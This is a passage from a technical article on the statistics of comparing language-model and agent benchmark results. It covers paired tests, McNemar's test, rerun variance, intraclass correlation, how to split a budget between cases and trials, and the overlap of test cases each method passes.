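In the example, *d* is 1 on the 12 cases that only B can pass and 0 on the other 288, so Var(*d*) is 0.04 − 0.04<sup>2</sup>, or 0.0384. Each method has 120 coin-flip cases with a variance of 0.25, so *v*<sub>A</sub> and *v*<sub>B</sub> are both 0.1. With one trial per case, the standard error is √(0.2384/300), or 2.8 points, so the true gap of 4 points has a z-score of 1.4. The table gives its z-score for other numbers of trials.

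| Trials per case | Unpaired | Paired, cases in general | Paired, only these 300 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.55 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| Unlimited | 1.3 | 3.5 | no limit |

Without pairing, the 4-point gap would not reach significance even with unlimited trials. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) found that, across 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard, pairing reduced the number of cases needed to detect a gap by a median factor of 2.15.

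The evaluator doesn't need to know the success probabilities, which are unknown in practice. The standard deviation of the *N* observed differences in pass rate, divided by √*N*, already includes both kinds of noise in the right proportions. Separate estimates of the two kinds are useful for deciding whether more trials would help, but they need a correction. With four trials per case, the observed differences in the example have a variance of 0.0884, of which 0.05 is leftover prediction noise that the evaluator must subtract to get the data variance. Wang tested this on two models with five trials per question on a math benchmark. Without the correction, the estimate of the data noise was off by about 70%, and adding more questions did not reduce the error.

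### Are the cases fixed?

The last column of the table applies if only these 300 cases matter. Var(*d*) then drops out, because repeating the experiment would use the same cases, and the standard error measures only how much the scores vary from run to run. Researchers disagree about whether this is a legitimate error bar.

Wang thinks it is seldom appropriate to count only prediction noise, the variation between repeated runs on the same questions. Doing so suits a driving theory test with published questions, or a set of famous open problems, where performance on those particular questions is what matters. On most benchmarks, people care about the underlying ability. Wang gives the example of two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions without any randomness, one getting 50 right and the other 52. Their scores don't vary between runs, yet few people would conclude that one model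 is better. Wang criticizes Terminal-Bench's published confidence intervals for including only prediction noise.

Kotawala also assumes the cases are drawn from a larger population, arguing that otherwise the gap between the methods is fixed and needs no test. That is true only if the methods' answers are fixed too, because sampled answers make the observed gap change from run to run even on the same cases.

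Ye (2026) argues for treating a benchmark's problems as fixed in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*. Anyone who repeats a comparison on a published benchmark will use the same problems, so in Ye's view their varying difficulty is not sampling noise. There is also often no real population from which the problems were drawn. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) used the 100 most recent public problems from the programming site LeetCode. They call treating these as a random draw an idealization, and they report their results with and without that assumption.

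The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since Ye accepts that questions such as whether reinforcement learning narrows what a model can solve are usually about problems in general. Run-to-run spread is enough to support the claim that B scores higher than A on this benchmark, but not that B is better at this kind of task, which is what most readers conclude from a comparison. In the example, B's advantage comes from 12 cases. Another 300 cases from the same population could easily contain as few as 5 or as many as 19 of that kind, and rerunning the original 300 would not show this variation.

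Even for a fixed benchmark, the standard deviation of a few run scores is a poor estimate of prediction noise. When Wang simulated five runs on 100 coin-flip questions, the variance of the five run scores typically differed from the true variance of the score by about 70%. An estimate built from the variance within each question was off by about 3%.

### McNemar's test for one trial per case

With one trial per case, cases that both methods pass or both fail say nothing about which is better. McNemar's test uses only the cases on which they disagree. If A alone passed *b* cases and B alone passed *c*, then under the hypothesis that the methods are equally good, each of these cases was equally likely to go either way. The test statistic is:

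χ<sup>2</sup> = (*c* − *b*)<sup>2</sup> / (*b* + *c*)

The square root of the statistic is a z-score. In the example, the 120 coin-flip cases produce on average 30 that only A passes and 30 that only B passes, and the 12 cases that only B can pass bring its total to 42. The statistic is 12<sup>2</sup>/72 = 2, so the z-score is 1.4, the same value the paired formula gives. The *p-value*, the probability of a split at least this uneven if the methods were equally good, is 0.16. With 72 disagreements, the difference would be significant only if B won at least 45 of them.

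When there are few disagreements, evaluators replace the normal approximation with exact coin-toss probabilities. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) follows the convention of using the exact test below 25 disagreements. The two tests can lead to different conclusions even on large benchmarks. Kotawala compared Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B on 10,042 questions, and their scores differed by 0.46 points. The approximate test gave a p-value of 0.049 and the exact test gave 0.054. Basing a conclusion on that difference in p-values would be unwise.

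McNemar's test is still common in experiments with one answer per problem. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (Jadhav, La Placa et al., 2026) uses it to compare 27 prompt variants on 164 programming problems for each of five OpenAI models. Four of the models answered at temperature zero. The fifth, o3-mini, accepts only a temperature of 1, so the differences between its results on two prompts include sampling noise. The test allows for that noise, but one trial per problem isn't enough to separate the noise from real effects on particular problems.

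### Several trials per case

With several trials per case, the evaluator first averages each method's trials on each case, then tests the *N* differences between the two methods' averages, for example with a *sign-flip permutation test*. If the two methods are equally good, a difference of +0.4 on some case could just as well have been −0.4. The evaluator therefore flips the signs of the differences at random many times, or tries every combination if there are few cases, and recomputes the average difference each time. The p-value is the share of these averages at least as far from zero as the observed one. With one trial per case, this is the exact version of McNemar's test.

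Another way is the *bootstrap*, which draws 300 cases with replacement from the original 300, keeps all the trials of each case together, and recalculates the gap. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of the gaps form a confidence interval. A third option is a mixed-effects logistic regression, which models the probability of passing and gives each case its own difficulty. *Judging the Judges* (2026) used one on 400 cases with five observations each, one per prompting strategy, and its results agreed closely with McNemar's test.

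Milletarì and Kundu's simulation showed that counting every trial as an independent observation makes a score look too precise. In a comparison, it overstates the evidence for a difference. With ten trials per case in the example, an evaluator could pair each of A's trials with B's same-numbered trial on the same case and run McNemar's test on all 3,000 pairs. Only B would pass in about 420 pairs and only A in about 300, for a z-score of 4.5. For a conclusion about cases in general, the correct value is 2.9, because there are still only 300 different cases. As the number of trials increases, the false z-score grows without limit, while the correct one levels off at 3.5. For a conclusion about only these 300 cases, the correct value is 4.9, so 4.5 is too low.

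Zhou and colleagues measured the same two errors for single scores. They ran 16 models five times on 99 of their problems. A confidence interval that treated each model's 495 results as independent was about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the fixed set.

Two protocols from 2026 show how much the choice of unit of observation matters. Ortin (2026), in *SafeLLM4SE*, treats the score of a whole run as one observation. Ortin demonstrates this by comparing a small Gemini model with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the 164 HumanEval problems, at a deliberately high temperature of 2.0. Ortin ran each model until the confidence interval for its average score was at most one point wide, which took 30 runs for Gemini and 67 for Qwen. Gemini averaged 93.4% and Qwen 82.4%. In the Mann–Whitney U test, which ranks all the run scores together, every Gemini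 run ranked above every Qwen run. The 95% interval for the gap was 10.3 to 11.6 points.

As Ortin notes for the individual scores, such intervals describe only these 164 problems. If we ignore pairing, the reported averages and spreads imply a further standard error of about 2.7 points from data noise, so an interval for problems in general would run from roughly 6 to 16 points. Pairing would probably narrow it. The gap is large enough that the conclusion still holds, but a one-point gap would have been significant on these 164 problems and not for problems in general. The protocol also needs more than three runs per method. With three, the smallest p-value the Mann–Whitney test can give is 0.1, even if every run of one method beats every run of the other.

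Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation*, use the task as the unit of analysis. They collected 2,705 attempts at writing secure programs, but for only 31 tasks. In one comparison, a model could revise its programs after receiving feedback from failed tests. Of 465 such programs, 80 went from failing to passing the final hidden tests and none went from passing to failing. McNemar's test on those counts would give a p-value of about 10<sup>−24</sup>. Liang and colleagues instead averaged the repetitions of each task and used sign-flip tests, corrected for multiple comparisons, and the smallest p-value in the whole study was 0.125.

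Each revision started from an identical program, so the 80 repairs are good evidence that feedback can help on these tasks. We can't conclude much about other tasks from this study, because each benchmark supplied only 9 or 11 tasks. More repetitions would barely have changed that.

### Small benchmarks and related cases

On small benchmarks, the normal approximation behind the z-score can be inaccurate. Suppose that B passes five cases out of 30 that A fails, and A passes none that B fails. The approximate McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.025, but the exact one is 2 × 0.5<sup>5</sup>, or 0.0625. The sign-flip test also needs at least six cases with a difference to reach significance at the 0.05 level, even if they all favor the same method and each has had a hundred trials.

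In simulations, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* found that 95% intervals based on the normal approximation contained the true score only 92.5% of the time with 100 cases. With fewer cases they did much worse, including in paired comparisons. Bootstrap intervals did no better. For a single score, the Wilson interval, a standard correction for proportions, was accurate. For paired comparisons, only the Bayesian methods were reliable on small benchmarks. With several hundred cases, as in the running example, the choice of method hardly matters.

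When cases in a benchmark are related, the score is also less certain than the number of cases suggests. If each source, such as a text passage or a code repository, supplies *m* cases, and results within a source have a correlation of *ρ*, the variance of the score grows by a factor of about 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. The same formula applies to repeated trials within a case. Miller found that allowing for shared passages tripled the standard error on one reading benchmark. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) drew samples of 100 math problems from a benchmark that creates many variants of each question template. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates. It rose to 9.2 points with ten variants of each of ten templates, and ordinary 95% intervals then contained the true score only 51% of the time. To account for related cases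 when comparing two methods, evaluators should resample or flip signs by source instead of by case.

### Dividing a budget between cases and trials

By Miller's sample-size formula, an evaluator who wants an 80% chance of detecting a gap needs this many cases:

*N* = (1.96 + 0.84)<sup>2</sup> × (Var(*d*) + (*v*<sub>A</sub> + *v*<sub>B</sub>)/*K*) / gap<sup>2</sup>

Detecting the 4-point gap takes about 1,170 cases with one trial each, 434 with four or 287 with ten. The total number of answers per method rises from 1,170 to about 1,740 and 2,870, so if adding cases takes no extra effort, it is best to run one trial on as many cases as possible.

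Messing (2026) found the same on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. Asking every question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as using the same budget first for more questions and then for different wordings of the prompt.

New cases are rarely free, however. Zhou and colleagues work out the best number of trials when each new case costs *c* and each trial costs *t*:

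best *K* = √[(prediction variance × *c*) / (data variance × *t*)]

Data noise was the main source of uncertainty in single scores on the programming problems, because models got the same result on all five runs for about 80% of the problems. Running five trials per problem was the best choice only if adding a problem took about 88 times the resources of running a trial. For the median model, unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14%.

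Repeating trials is still worthwhile in a comparison, because pairing removes much of the data noise but leaves the prediction noise. In the running example, the prediction variance of the gap is about five times the data variance. Five trials are then best when a new case costs about five times as much as running both methods on it once. The example favors repetition because A and B are identical on 288 cases, but Wang found that prediction noise usually exceeds data noise in real paired comparisons too. Zhang and colleagues also point out that the benchmark is typically fixed, so the number of trials is often the only thing an evaluator can change.

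The trials don't have to be spread evenly. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, divided 1,100 outputs per model between new tasks and repeats on a programming benchmark, and got confidence intervals a median of 30.6% narrower than with uniform random sampling. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, stops sampling where the estimates are already precise. In an evaluation with 200 cases and ten planned trials of each, this saved 57% to 97% of the trials without changing the overall conclusions. By contrast, adding trials until a gap becomes significant produces false alarms far more than 5% of the time unless the evaluator uses a stricter threshold.

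### When the test finds no difference

A non-significant result often means only that the experiment was too small. B really is 4 points better than A, but a comparison with one trial per case has only about a 30% chance of producing a significant result. The chance rises to 57% with three trials and 82% with ten. A single-trial comparison that does reach significance overstates the gain, because the observed gap must be at least 5.5 points to be significant.

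If the evaluator observes a gain of exactly 4 points with one trial per case, the 95% confidence interval runs from −1.5 to 9.5 points, so the data are compatible with no gain and with a gain more than twice the true one. Kotawala therefore describes such gaps as unresolved instead of calling the models equal.

To show that two methods are practically equal, the evaluator must choose a margin in advance, say 2 points either way, and show that the whole interval lies inside it. This takes more data than many people expect. Suppose a third method has the same success probability as A on every case. With three trials per case, the interval extends 2.9 points on either side of the observed gap, so it cannot fit inside the margin. With ten trials, it extends 1.6 points and fits only if the observed gap is under 0.4 points, which would happen less than 40% of the time.

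## Experiments that rerun an unchanged system

The calculations for methods A and B used invented success probabilities. To find out how much real scores vary by chance, researchers run an unchanged system on the same cases many times.

Bjarnason and colleagues combined three open-weight models with two agent programs, nano-agent and R2E-Gym, and ran each combination at two temperatures. The models were Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (Qwen3-32B with further training on programming tasks) and the 123-billion-parameter Devstral-2. They ran each of the 12 configurations ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for 60,000 attempts in total.

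The best and worst of each configuration's ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviations ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. The standard deviation is more useful for planning other experiments, because the gap between best and worst tends to grow with the number of runs. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two runs of the same agent differ by more than 2 points about a third of the time.

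Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the standard deviation of the scores for any of the six combinations of model and agent program. Temperature zero only delays the point where two attempts first differ. For DeepSWE on nano-agent, the median position of the first differing token moved from 5 to 56, still within the first 1% of the attempt. After that, as in the Django example, the agent may run different commands and see different output. Temperature zero also lowered DeepSWE's score from 31.4% to 20.4% with nano-agent and from 34.4% to 19.2% with R2E-Gym.

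At its usual temperature with R2E-Gym, DeepSWE had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%, so five attempts give both passes and failures on about 37% of the tasks. Devstral-2 on nano-agent was more consistent, with a pass@1 of 63.5%, a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%, but five attempts still give mixed results on about 27% of the tasks.

### How many runs a small gain needs

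Bjarnason and colleagues also worked out how many runs an evaluator needs to detect a given gain. If *σ* is the standard deviation of the run scores and *Δ* the true gain, an 80% chance of a significant result at the 0.05 level requires this many runs of each agent:

*n* = 2 × [(1.96 + 0.84) × *σ* / *Δ*]<sup>2</sup>

The table gives the results for the smallest, median and largest standard deviations in the experiment.

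| True gain | *σ* = 0.7 points | *σ* = 1.5 points | *σ* = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 runs | 9 runs | 13 runs |
| 5 points | 1 run | 2 runs | 3 runs |

Detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many runs. By the same formula, at the median standard deviation, three runs of each agent are enough to reliably detect a gain of 3.4 points, and ten runs are enough for a gain of 1.9 points.

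The formula assumes that run scores follow a normal distribution and that both agents have the same, known standard deviation, *σ*. Normality is the safer assumption. Eleven of the 12 configurations passed a test for it, and although ten runs are too few for a strong test, a sum of 500 independent passes and failures should be close to normal anyway. Assuming a known *σ* is riskier, because an estimate from ten runs is typically off by about a quarter and the required number of runs depends on *σ*². The smallest entries in the table are the least realistic, since an evaluator with one run of each agent can't estimate *σ* from run scores at all. Estimating the noise from disagreements within each task, as Wang recommends, largely avoids this problem.

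The table also applies only to these 500 tasks. If the gap between two agents' success probabilities varied across tasks as much as it does for A and B, data noise alone would leave a standard error of 0.9 points on 500 tasks. A 1-point gain could then never be significant for programming tasks in general, even with far more than 36 runs.

### Random seeds on small mathematics benchmarks

If trials are independent, the number of cases limits how much a score can vary between runs. With *N* cases and an average score of *m*, the standard deviation of a run's score is at most √[*m*(1 − *m*)/*N*]. It equals this limit when every case has the same success probability. The limit is at most 2.2 percentage points for 500 cases and 9.1 for the 30 problems of AIME'24.

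*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) measured this variation for nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. Each model was run with 20 random seeds (a seed is the number that starts the software's random draws) on the 30 problems of AIME'24, the 40 problems of AMC'23 and MATH500. The paper reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. A standard deviation of 15 points is too large for independent trials on 30 problems, so that figure is probably the difference between the best and the worst seed.

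Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten runs on such benchmarks. Averaging ten runs lowers the largest possible standard deviation on AIME'24 to 2.9 points, less than the 3.3 points one problem is worth. This is enough to rank models whose scores are far apart, but not models that differ by only 2 or 3 points.

They also found that the AIME'24 improvements from several reinforcement learning methods fell within the range of scores that the original 1.5-billion-parameter model produced with different seeds. A single run therefore could not have demonstrated these improvements, although they could still be real, because a real gain can be smaller than the spread of single runs. Their repeated evaluations under common settings are better evidence, and these showed little or no significant gain from reinforcement learning on models of this type.

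### Steady totals and unsteady cases

A score can stay almost the same from run to run while the set of solved cases changes. *SWE-agent* (2024) reports six runs of its GPT-4 agent on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 programming tasks. Each run solved between 17.3% and 18.7% of the tasks, but the agent solved 32.7% of them at least once across the six runs.

Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) report a larger example in *SWE-PROOF*. They added formal specifications to the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. A formal specification states precisely what the repaired code must do, in a language that a program can check. They ran Claude Opus 4.8 four times in each of seven settings, three of which are in the table. In specification synthesis, the model writes the specification, and a panel of three language models judges whether it is correct and covers the whole issue. In the other two settings shown,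 the model repairs the code, which is checked with the benchmark's tests. The last column is calculated from the published counts of how often each task passed.

| Setting | Average score | Highest minus lowest run | Passed in at least one run | Passed in all four runs | Tasks whose result differs between two runs, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair without help | 85.1% | 1.6 points | 89.8% | 79.0% | 29 of 500 |
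| Repair with a correct specification | 96.5% | 0.6 points | 98.6% | 93.0% | 16 of 500 |
| Specification synthesis | 49.6% | 2.8 points | 72.2% | 23.6% | 135 of 500 |

In specification synthesis, the share of tasks passed in at least one of the four runs is 48.6 percentage points higher than the share passed in all four, although the runs' overall pass rates differ by at most 2.8 points. The overall rate is steady because the changes between runs nearly cancel. About 135 tasks change their result between two runs, roughly half from pass to fail and half from fail to pass. If each change is equally likely to go either way, the net change is about √135, or 12 tasks, which is 2.3 points.

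Totals can also be steady because few cases have uncertain outcomes. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports results for an unchanged small coding agent that attempted each of 128 tasks eight times, four times in each of two sessions. The agent solved 20.1% of its attempts in one session and 18.9% in the other. It never solved 83 of the tasks, always solved 10, and had mixed results on only 35. An evaluator who saw only the totals could not tell that this agent was more consistent on individual cases than specification synthesis was.

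About 250 tasks failed in each run of specification synthesis, but only 139 failed in all four. This means that close to half of the failures in any one run were on tasks that the same model passed in another. Someone who read through one run's failures to find abilities the model lacks would be misled by many of them.

Some of the inconsistency in specification synthesis may come from the judges. The panel split two to one on 18% of the specifications, so judging the same specification again might sometimes reverse the result. *When Coding Agents Outpace Review* (2026) measures the two sources of variation separately on 43 programming cases judged by a language model. Repeating the agent's work three times gave an average standard deviation of 8.8 points in a case's score, while judging one set of results three times gave 2.4. If the proportions are similar for specification synthesis, most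 of the inconsistency comes from the model that writes the specifications, but Ma and colleagues did not check this.

The GPT-4 agent's six totals illustrate Wang's finding that a few run scores are a poor guide to prediction noise. The agent's pass@2 was 6.0 points higher than its pass@1, and this difference estimates the average of *p*(1 − *p*). It implies a standard deviation of 1.4 points between runs, but the six totals had a standard deviation of only 0.5, probably by luck. The same caution applies to *Chronos Enables Code Agents to Reason over Software Evolution* (2026), in which five runs of one agent on SWE-bench Verified scored between 79.6% and 80.6%. Their standard deviation was 0.37 points, but with only five runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation is about 0.2 to 1.1 points.

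Five runs are therefore also too few to rank agents by stability. *SWE-Doctor* (2026) describes its agent as the least variable of three because its run scores had a standard deviation of 2.0 points, against 2.2 and 3.4 for the others. That difference could easily be due to chance. The results for individual issues are better evidence of consistency. SWE-Doctor solved 40% of the issues in all five runs, compared with 24% for each of the other agents.

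### Intraclass correlation

The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) expresses in one number how much of the variation in results comes from differences between cases:

ICC = Var(*p*) / (Var(*p*) + E[*p*(1 − *p*)])

The ICC is the data variance divided by the sum of the data variance and the prediction variance. It is 1 if each case always passes or always fails, as under method C, and 0 if all cases have the same success probability, as under method D. The counts from Ma and colleagues give an ICC of about 0.77 for repair without help and 0.46 for specification synthesis.

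*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) proposes reporting the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) next to the score. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues tested agents based on GPT-4o and GPT-5 on GAIA, a benchmark of research questions that require tools, with 64 runs per question at three levels of difficulty. The ICC ranged from 0.304 to 0.774. On 50 questions from FRAMES, which tests whether a model can combine facts from several documents, it ranged from 0.50 to 0.71 across models.

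On the 26 hardest GAIA questions, the GPT-4o agent scored 6.6% with an ICC of 0.304, and the GPT-5 agent scored 44.2% with an ICC of 0.629. Mustahsan and colleagues call the GPT-4o agent's single-run results essentially unreliable there. But for a fixed set of cases, the standard deviation of a run's score is

√[(1 − ICC) × *m*(1 − *m*) / *N*]

which gives about 4.1 points for the GPT-4o agent and 5.9 points for the GPT-5 agent. The agent with the higher ICC has the noisier score, because a score near 44% has more room to vary than one near 7%.

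For the same reason, their advice to trust an improvement in accuracy only if the ICC rises too is too strict. Suppose an agent always passes half of the cases and never passes the rest, and an improved version still always passes the first half but also passes the others on half of its attempts. The average score rises from 50% to 75%. This gain is real, but the ICC falls from 1 to 0.33 because systematic failures have become random ones. A paired test is the right tool for deciding whether one agent is better, while the ICC is useful for deciding whether more trials would help.

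Findings on how many trials it takes to estimate the ICC vary widely. Mustahsan and colleagues found that it stabilized after 8 to 16 trials per question on structured tasks but required at least 32 on complex reasoning. Zhou and colleagues found two or three sufficient on their programming problems. When they estimated the ICC from two or three runs on half of the problems and compared it with the value for the other half, the average error was 0.09 to 0.11. Using all five runs would only have reduced the error to 0.08, because most of it came from how the problems were split. The ICC is estimated from all the cases together, so a few trials per problem give a better estimate with a hundred problems than with the 26 hardest GAIA questions, most of which the GPT-4o agent almost never answered correctly.

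### Repeating the whole method

Some methods produce a different system each time they run. Training a model twice with the same recipe gives two different models, and a program that improves prompts automatically will write different prompts each time. Running one of these systems a hundred times measures that system precisely, but doesn't show how good the method's next system would be.

*The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) measured both sources of variation for "agent evolution" methods, in which a language model repeatedly proposes changes to an agent's prompts, stored notes or program code. Most of these methods keep the changes that score higher on a set of tasks. The result is called an artifact. Zeng and colleagues ran seven methods 8 or 16 times for each combination of model and benchmark they tested, and evaluated every artifact 8 or 16 times, for a total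 of 1,030 evolution runs and more than 2.1 million test attempts.

They divide the variance of a reported score into two components:

variance of the score = *σ*<sup>2</sup> + *τ*<sup>2</sup>

Here *σ*<sup>2</sup> is the evaluation noise, the variance in scores when the same artifact is retested on the same test. The *run-to-run variance* *τ*<sup>2</sup> is the variance in true quality between artifacts from separate evolution runs. The standard deviation *σ* was between 1.0 and 4.5 points, while *τ* ranged from 0 to 12.3. The extreme case was the method Meta-Harness with GPT-5.4 nano on OfficeQA, a set of questions about US Treasury documents. Retesting one artifact changed the score by about 2 points, while evolving a new artifact changed it by about 12.

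To detect a true difference *Δ* between two methods with 80% probability, an evaluator needs this many evolution runs of each, if every artifact takes the test *M* times:

*N* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)<sup>2</sup> × (*τ*<sup>2</sup> + *σ*<sup>2</sup>/*M*) / *Δ*<sup>2</sup>

This formula adds run-to-run variance to the one from Bjarnason and colleagues. Zeng and colleagues applied it to typically reported margins. In 171 results from nine papers on agent evolution, the new method beat its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points. None of the results included a variance estimate, and only six averaged over more than one evolution run. The table shows how many evolution runs per method a 3.4-point difference requires, and how often a single evolution run with a single test picks the best of four methods.

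| Benchmark | Runs needed, one test per artifact | Runs needed, many tests per artifact | Single run picks the best of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench (editing spreadsheets) | 5 | 1 | 67% |
| OfficeQA | 10 | 5 | 51% |
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 19 | 9 | 73% |
| Terminal-Bench | 23 | 3 | 33% |

On Terminal-Bench, most of the variance is evaluation noise, so testing each artifact repeatedly reduces the number of evolution runs needed from 23 to 3. On ALFWorld, artifacts from different runs differ more in quality, and the evaluator still needs nine runs no matter how often each artifact is tested.

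A single run picks the best method more often on ALFWorld than on any other benchmark, even though resolving a 3.4-point difference there takes many runs, because the methods differ by more than 3.4 points. On Terminal-Bench, a single run picks the best of four methods 33% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The four methods' averages there often lie within a point or two of each other. Zeng and colleagues treat the method with the highest average over all their runs as the best, but with eight runs per method, a 1-point difference in those averages is itself uncertain. The 33% therefore reflects near-ties as well as noise. Picking the wrong one of two nearly equal methods matters little to a user, but it undermines a paper that claims to have found the better one.

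Evaluation noise also distorts the scores that the methods use while they run. On Terminal-Bench, Zeng and colleagues retested every intermediate artifact from 16 evolution runs. The methods had tested each candidate once per task, and those scores rose by 6.9 to 9.0 points over the runs. With eight new trials per task, the change was between −3.2 and +0.4 points. Keeping the higher-scoring candidate favors lucky scores, which do not carry over to the next test.

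Experiments that train models have the same problem, and repeating them takes more compute. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), coding agents fine-tuned a small model with three training seeds, and most benchmark scores had standard deviations of 1 to 3 points across seeds, with a maximum of 6.9. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) trained one configuration three times and estimated that confirming its largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds per method, and that confirming a 3.2-point effect would take about 40. These estimates are rough because, with only three training runs, the 95% confidence interval for a standard deviation extends from about half the estimated value to six times that value.

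### What reruns leave open

Rerunning the same cases can't show that a result holds on other cases. If the 500 tasks are treated as a sample of programming issues, the 95% interval from one run of Claude Opus 4.8 repairing code without help is about 3.1 points on either side of the score. Based on the published counts, unlimited repetition would narrow that only to about 2.7 points. Ma and colleagues also conclude that the limited number of tasks reduces precision more than four repetitions improve it.

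However, they draw too strong a conclusion from one of their comparisons. Asking the model to write a specification before repairing the code changed the score by an average of −0.25 points over four repetitions, with no consistent sign. They call the effect "genuinely null rather than small", but the four differences give a 95% interval of roughly −1.7 to +1.2 points even for these 500 tasks, so a small effect in either direction remains possible.

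Reruns also depend on the system staying unchanged. Bjarnason and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B and DeepSWE on their own machines, where nobody could have replaced the model between runs, and the scores still varied. They accessed Devstral-2 through its developer's servers, which is how most evaluators access commercial models. A provider can update the model or its software on such servers without notice. If that happens partway through the runs, the average score describes neither version. Zhou and colleagues sent all five requests for each problem in one batch job, which makes a change between trials less likely. They acknowledge that they did not monitor the providers for such changes, and they can't detect a gradual change from their data because they don't know the order in which the servers processed the requests. Hardware may also affect scores. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same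 models on five computing clusters and found differences of up to 8 points on AIME'24, although some of that may be seed noise.

Running the old and new methods at the same time is a sensible precaution, because any change then affects both. *Contain, Conform, Compare* put the baseline in the same job queue as every candidate, which also made it possible to compare the baseline with itself across sessions. The 1.2-point difference was within the expected noise, but a difference would have needed to be almost 3 points to stand out.

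Finally, a faulty grader makes the same error on every rerun. The developers of one evolution method released a version of the SpreadsheetBench evaluation that, unlike the official one, did not recalculate formulas before grading, so it treated cells with formulas as empty. Under that grader, agent evolution raised GPT-5.4 nano's score from 33.5% to 64.6%, averaged over 16 tests. Zeng and colleagues got 62.5% with the original prompt plus one instruction to write computed values instead of formulas. When they recalculated the formulas before grading, the original agent scored 58.0% and the evolved one 64.7%. The 31-point gain was far larger than the noise and would have appeared in every repetition, but most of it came from the grader.

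## Comparing which test cases each method passed

Two methods can have the same score and still pass different test cases. Suppose one agent is good at database code and another at user interfaces. A test on their average scores would find no difference, but a developer who sends each task to the right agent will do better than with either one alone. Evaluators therefore also compare which cases each method passed. They count the *union* (cases that at least one run in a group passed), the *intersection* (cases that every run in the group passed) and the *exclusive passes* (cases that one method passed and the other failed).

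One run of each method is enough to produce these counts. But two runs of the same method also pass different cases, so the counts are hard to interpret without the same counts comparing repeated runs of a single method.

### Three uses of intersections

The intersection of k runs of one method is the set of cases that the method passed every time. The fraction of benchmark cases in this set estimates pass^k, which measures the method's consistency.

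The intersection of the test cases that two methods passed is meant to measure how similar their abilities are. If it contains nearly every case that the weaker method passed, the stronger method can probably replace the weaker one. Otherwise, each method may have abilities that the other lacks.

Researchers also compare cost, speed or answer length only on the cases that all methods passed. Otherwise, a method that solves only short tasks would look cheap.

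### How many exclusive passes chance produces

In the invented benchmark of 300 cases, methods A and B both always pass 60 cases and both pass another 120 half the time. B also always passes 12 cases that A never passes. On average, one run of each gives these results:

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **A passes** | 90 | 30 |
| **A fails** | 42 | 138 |

A passed 30 cases that B failed, but only by chance, since A is not the better method on any case. Chance also explains 30 of the 42 cases that only B passed. If the evaluator ran A twice and compared the runs, each run would pass 30 cases that the other failed.

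A short derivation shows how to correct for this. Let *p* and *q* be the two methods' success probabilities on a case. If the trials are independent, one run of each method gives different results with probability

*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*) = *p* + *q* − 2*pq*

Two runs of the first method differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and two runs of the second with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). The average of these two is *p* + *q* − *p*<sup>2</sup> − *q*<sup>2</sup>. Subtracting it from the disagreement between the methods leaves *p*<sup>2</sup> + *q*<sup>2</sup> − 2*pq*, which is (*p* − *q*)<sup>2</sup>. Summed over all the cases:

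expected disagreement between methods − average expected disagreement between two runs of the same method = Σ (*p<sub>i</sub>* − *q<sub>i</sub>*)<sup>2</sup>

In the example, A and B disagree on 72 cases, and two runs of either method disagree on 60. The excess of 12 is the number of cases on which the methods really differ. Estimating this excess requires at least two runs of each method, because one run of each gives only the 72.

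By the same algebra, the expected union of one run of each method is larger than the average of the two same-method unions by half of the sum, and the expected intersection is smaller by the same amount. One run each of A and B covers 162 cases, while two runs of A cover 150 and two runs of B cover 162. For any number of methods, running each once is expected to cover at least as many cases as the average from using all those runs on a single method. It may still cover no more than rerunning the best method. In this example, after one run of B, a second run of B adds as many cases as a run of A.

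Part of the excess can come from a difference in average score. If the two methods' average scores on *N* cases differ by *g*, the sum is at least *Ng*<sup>2</sup>, even if one method is better by the same amount on every case. Only an excess well above that minimum suggests that the methods have different strengths.

Squaring also makes the excess insensitive to moderate differences in pass rate. If one method passes each of 100 cases 70% of the time and the other passes each 50% of the time, the score gap is 20 points, but the excess is only four disagreements. A paired test on the scores is better at detecting this kind of general improvement. The overlap is more useful when two methods have similar scores but, on some cases, one always passes and the other always fails.

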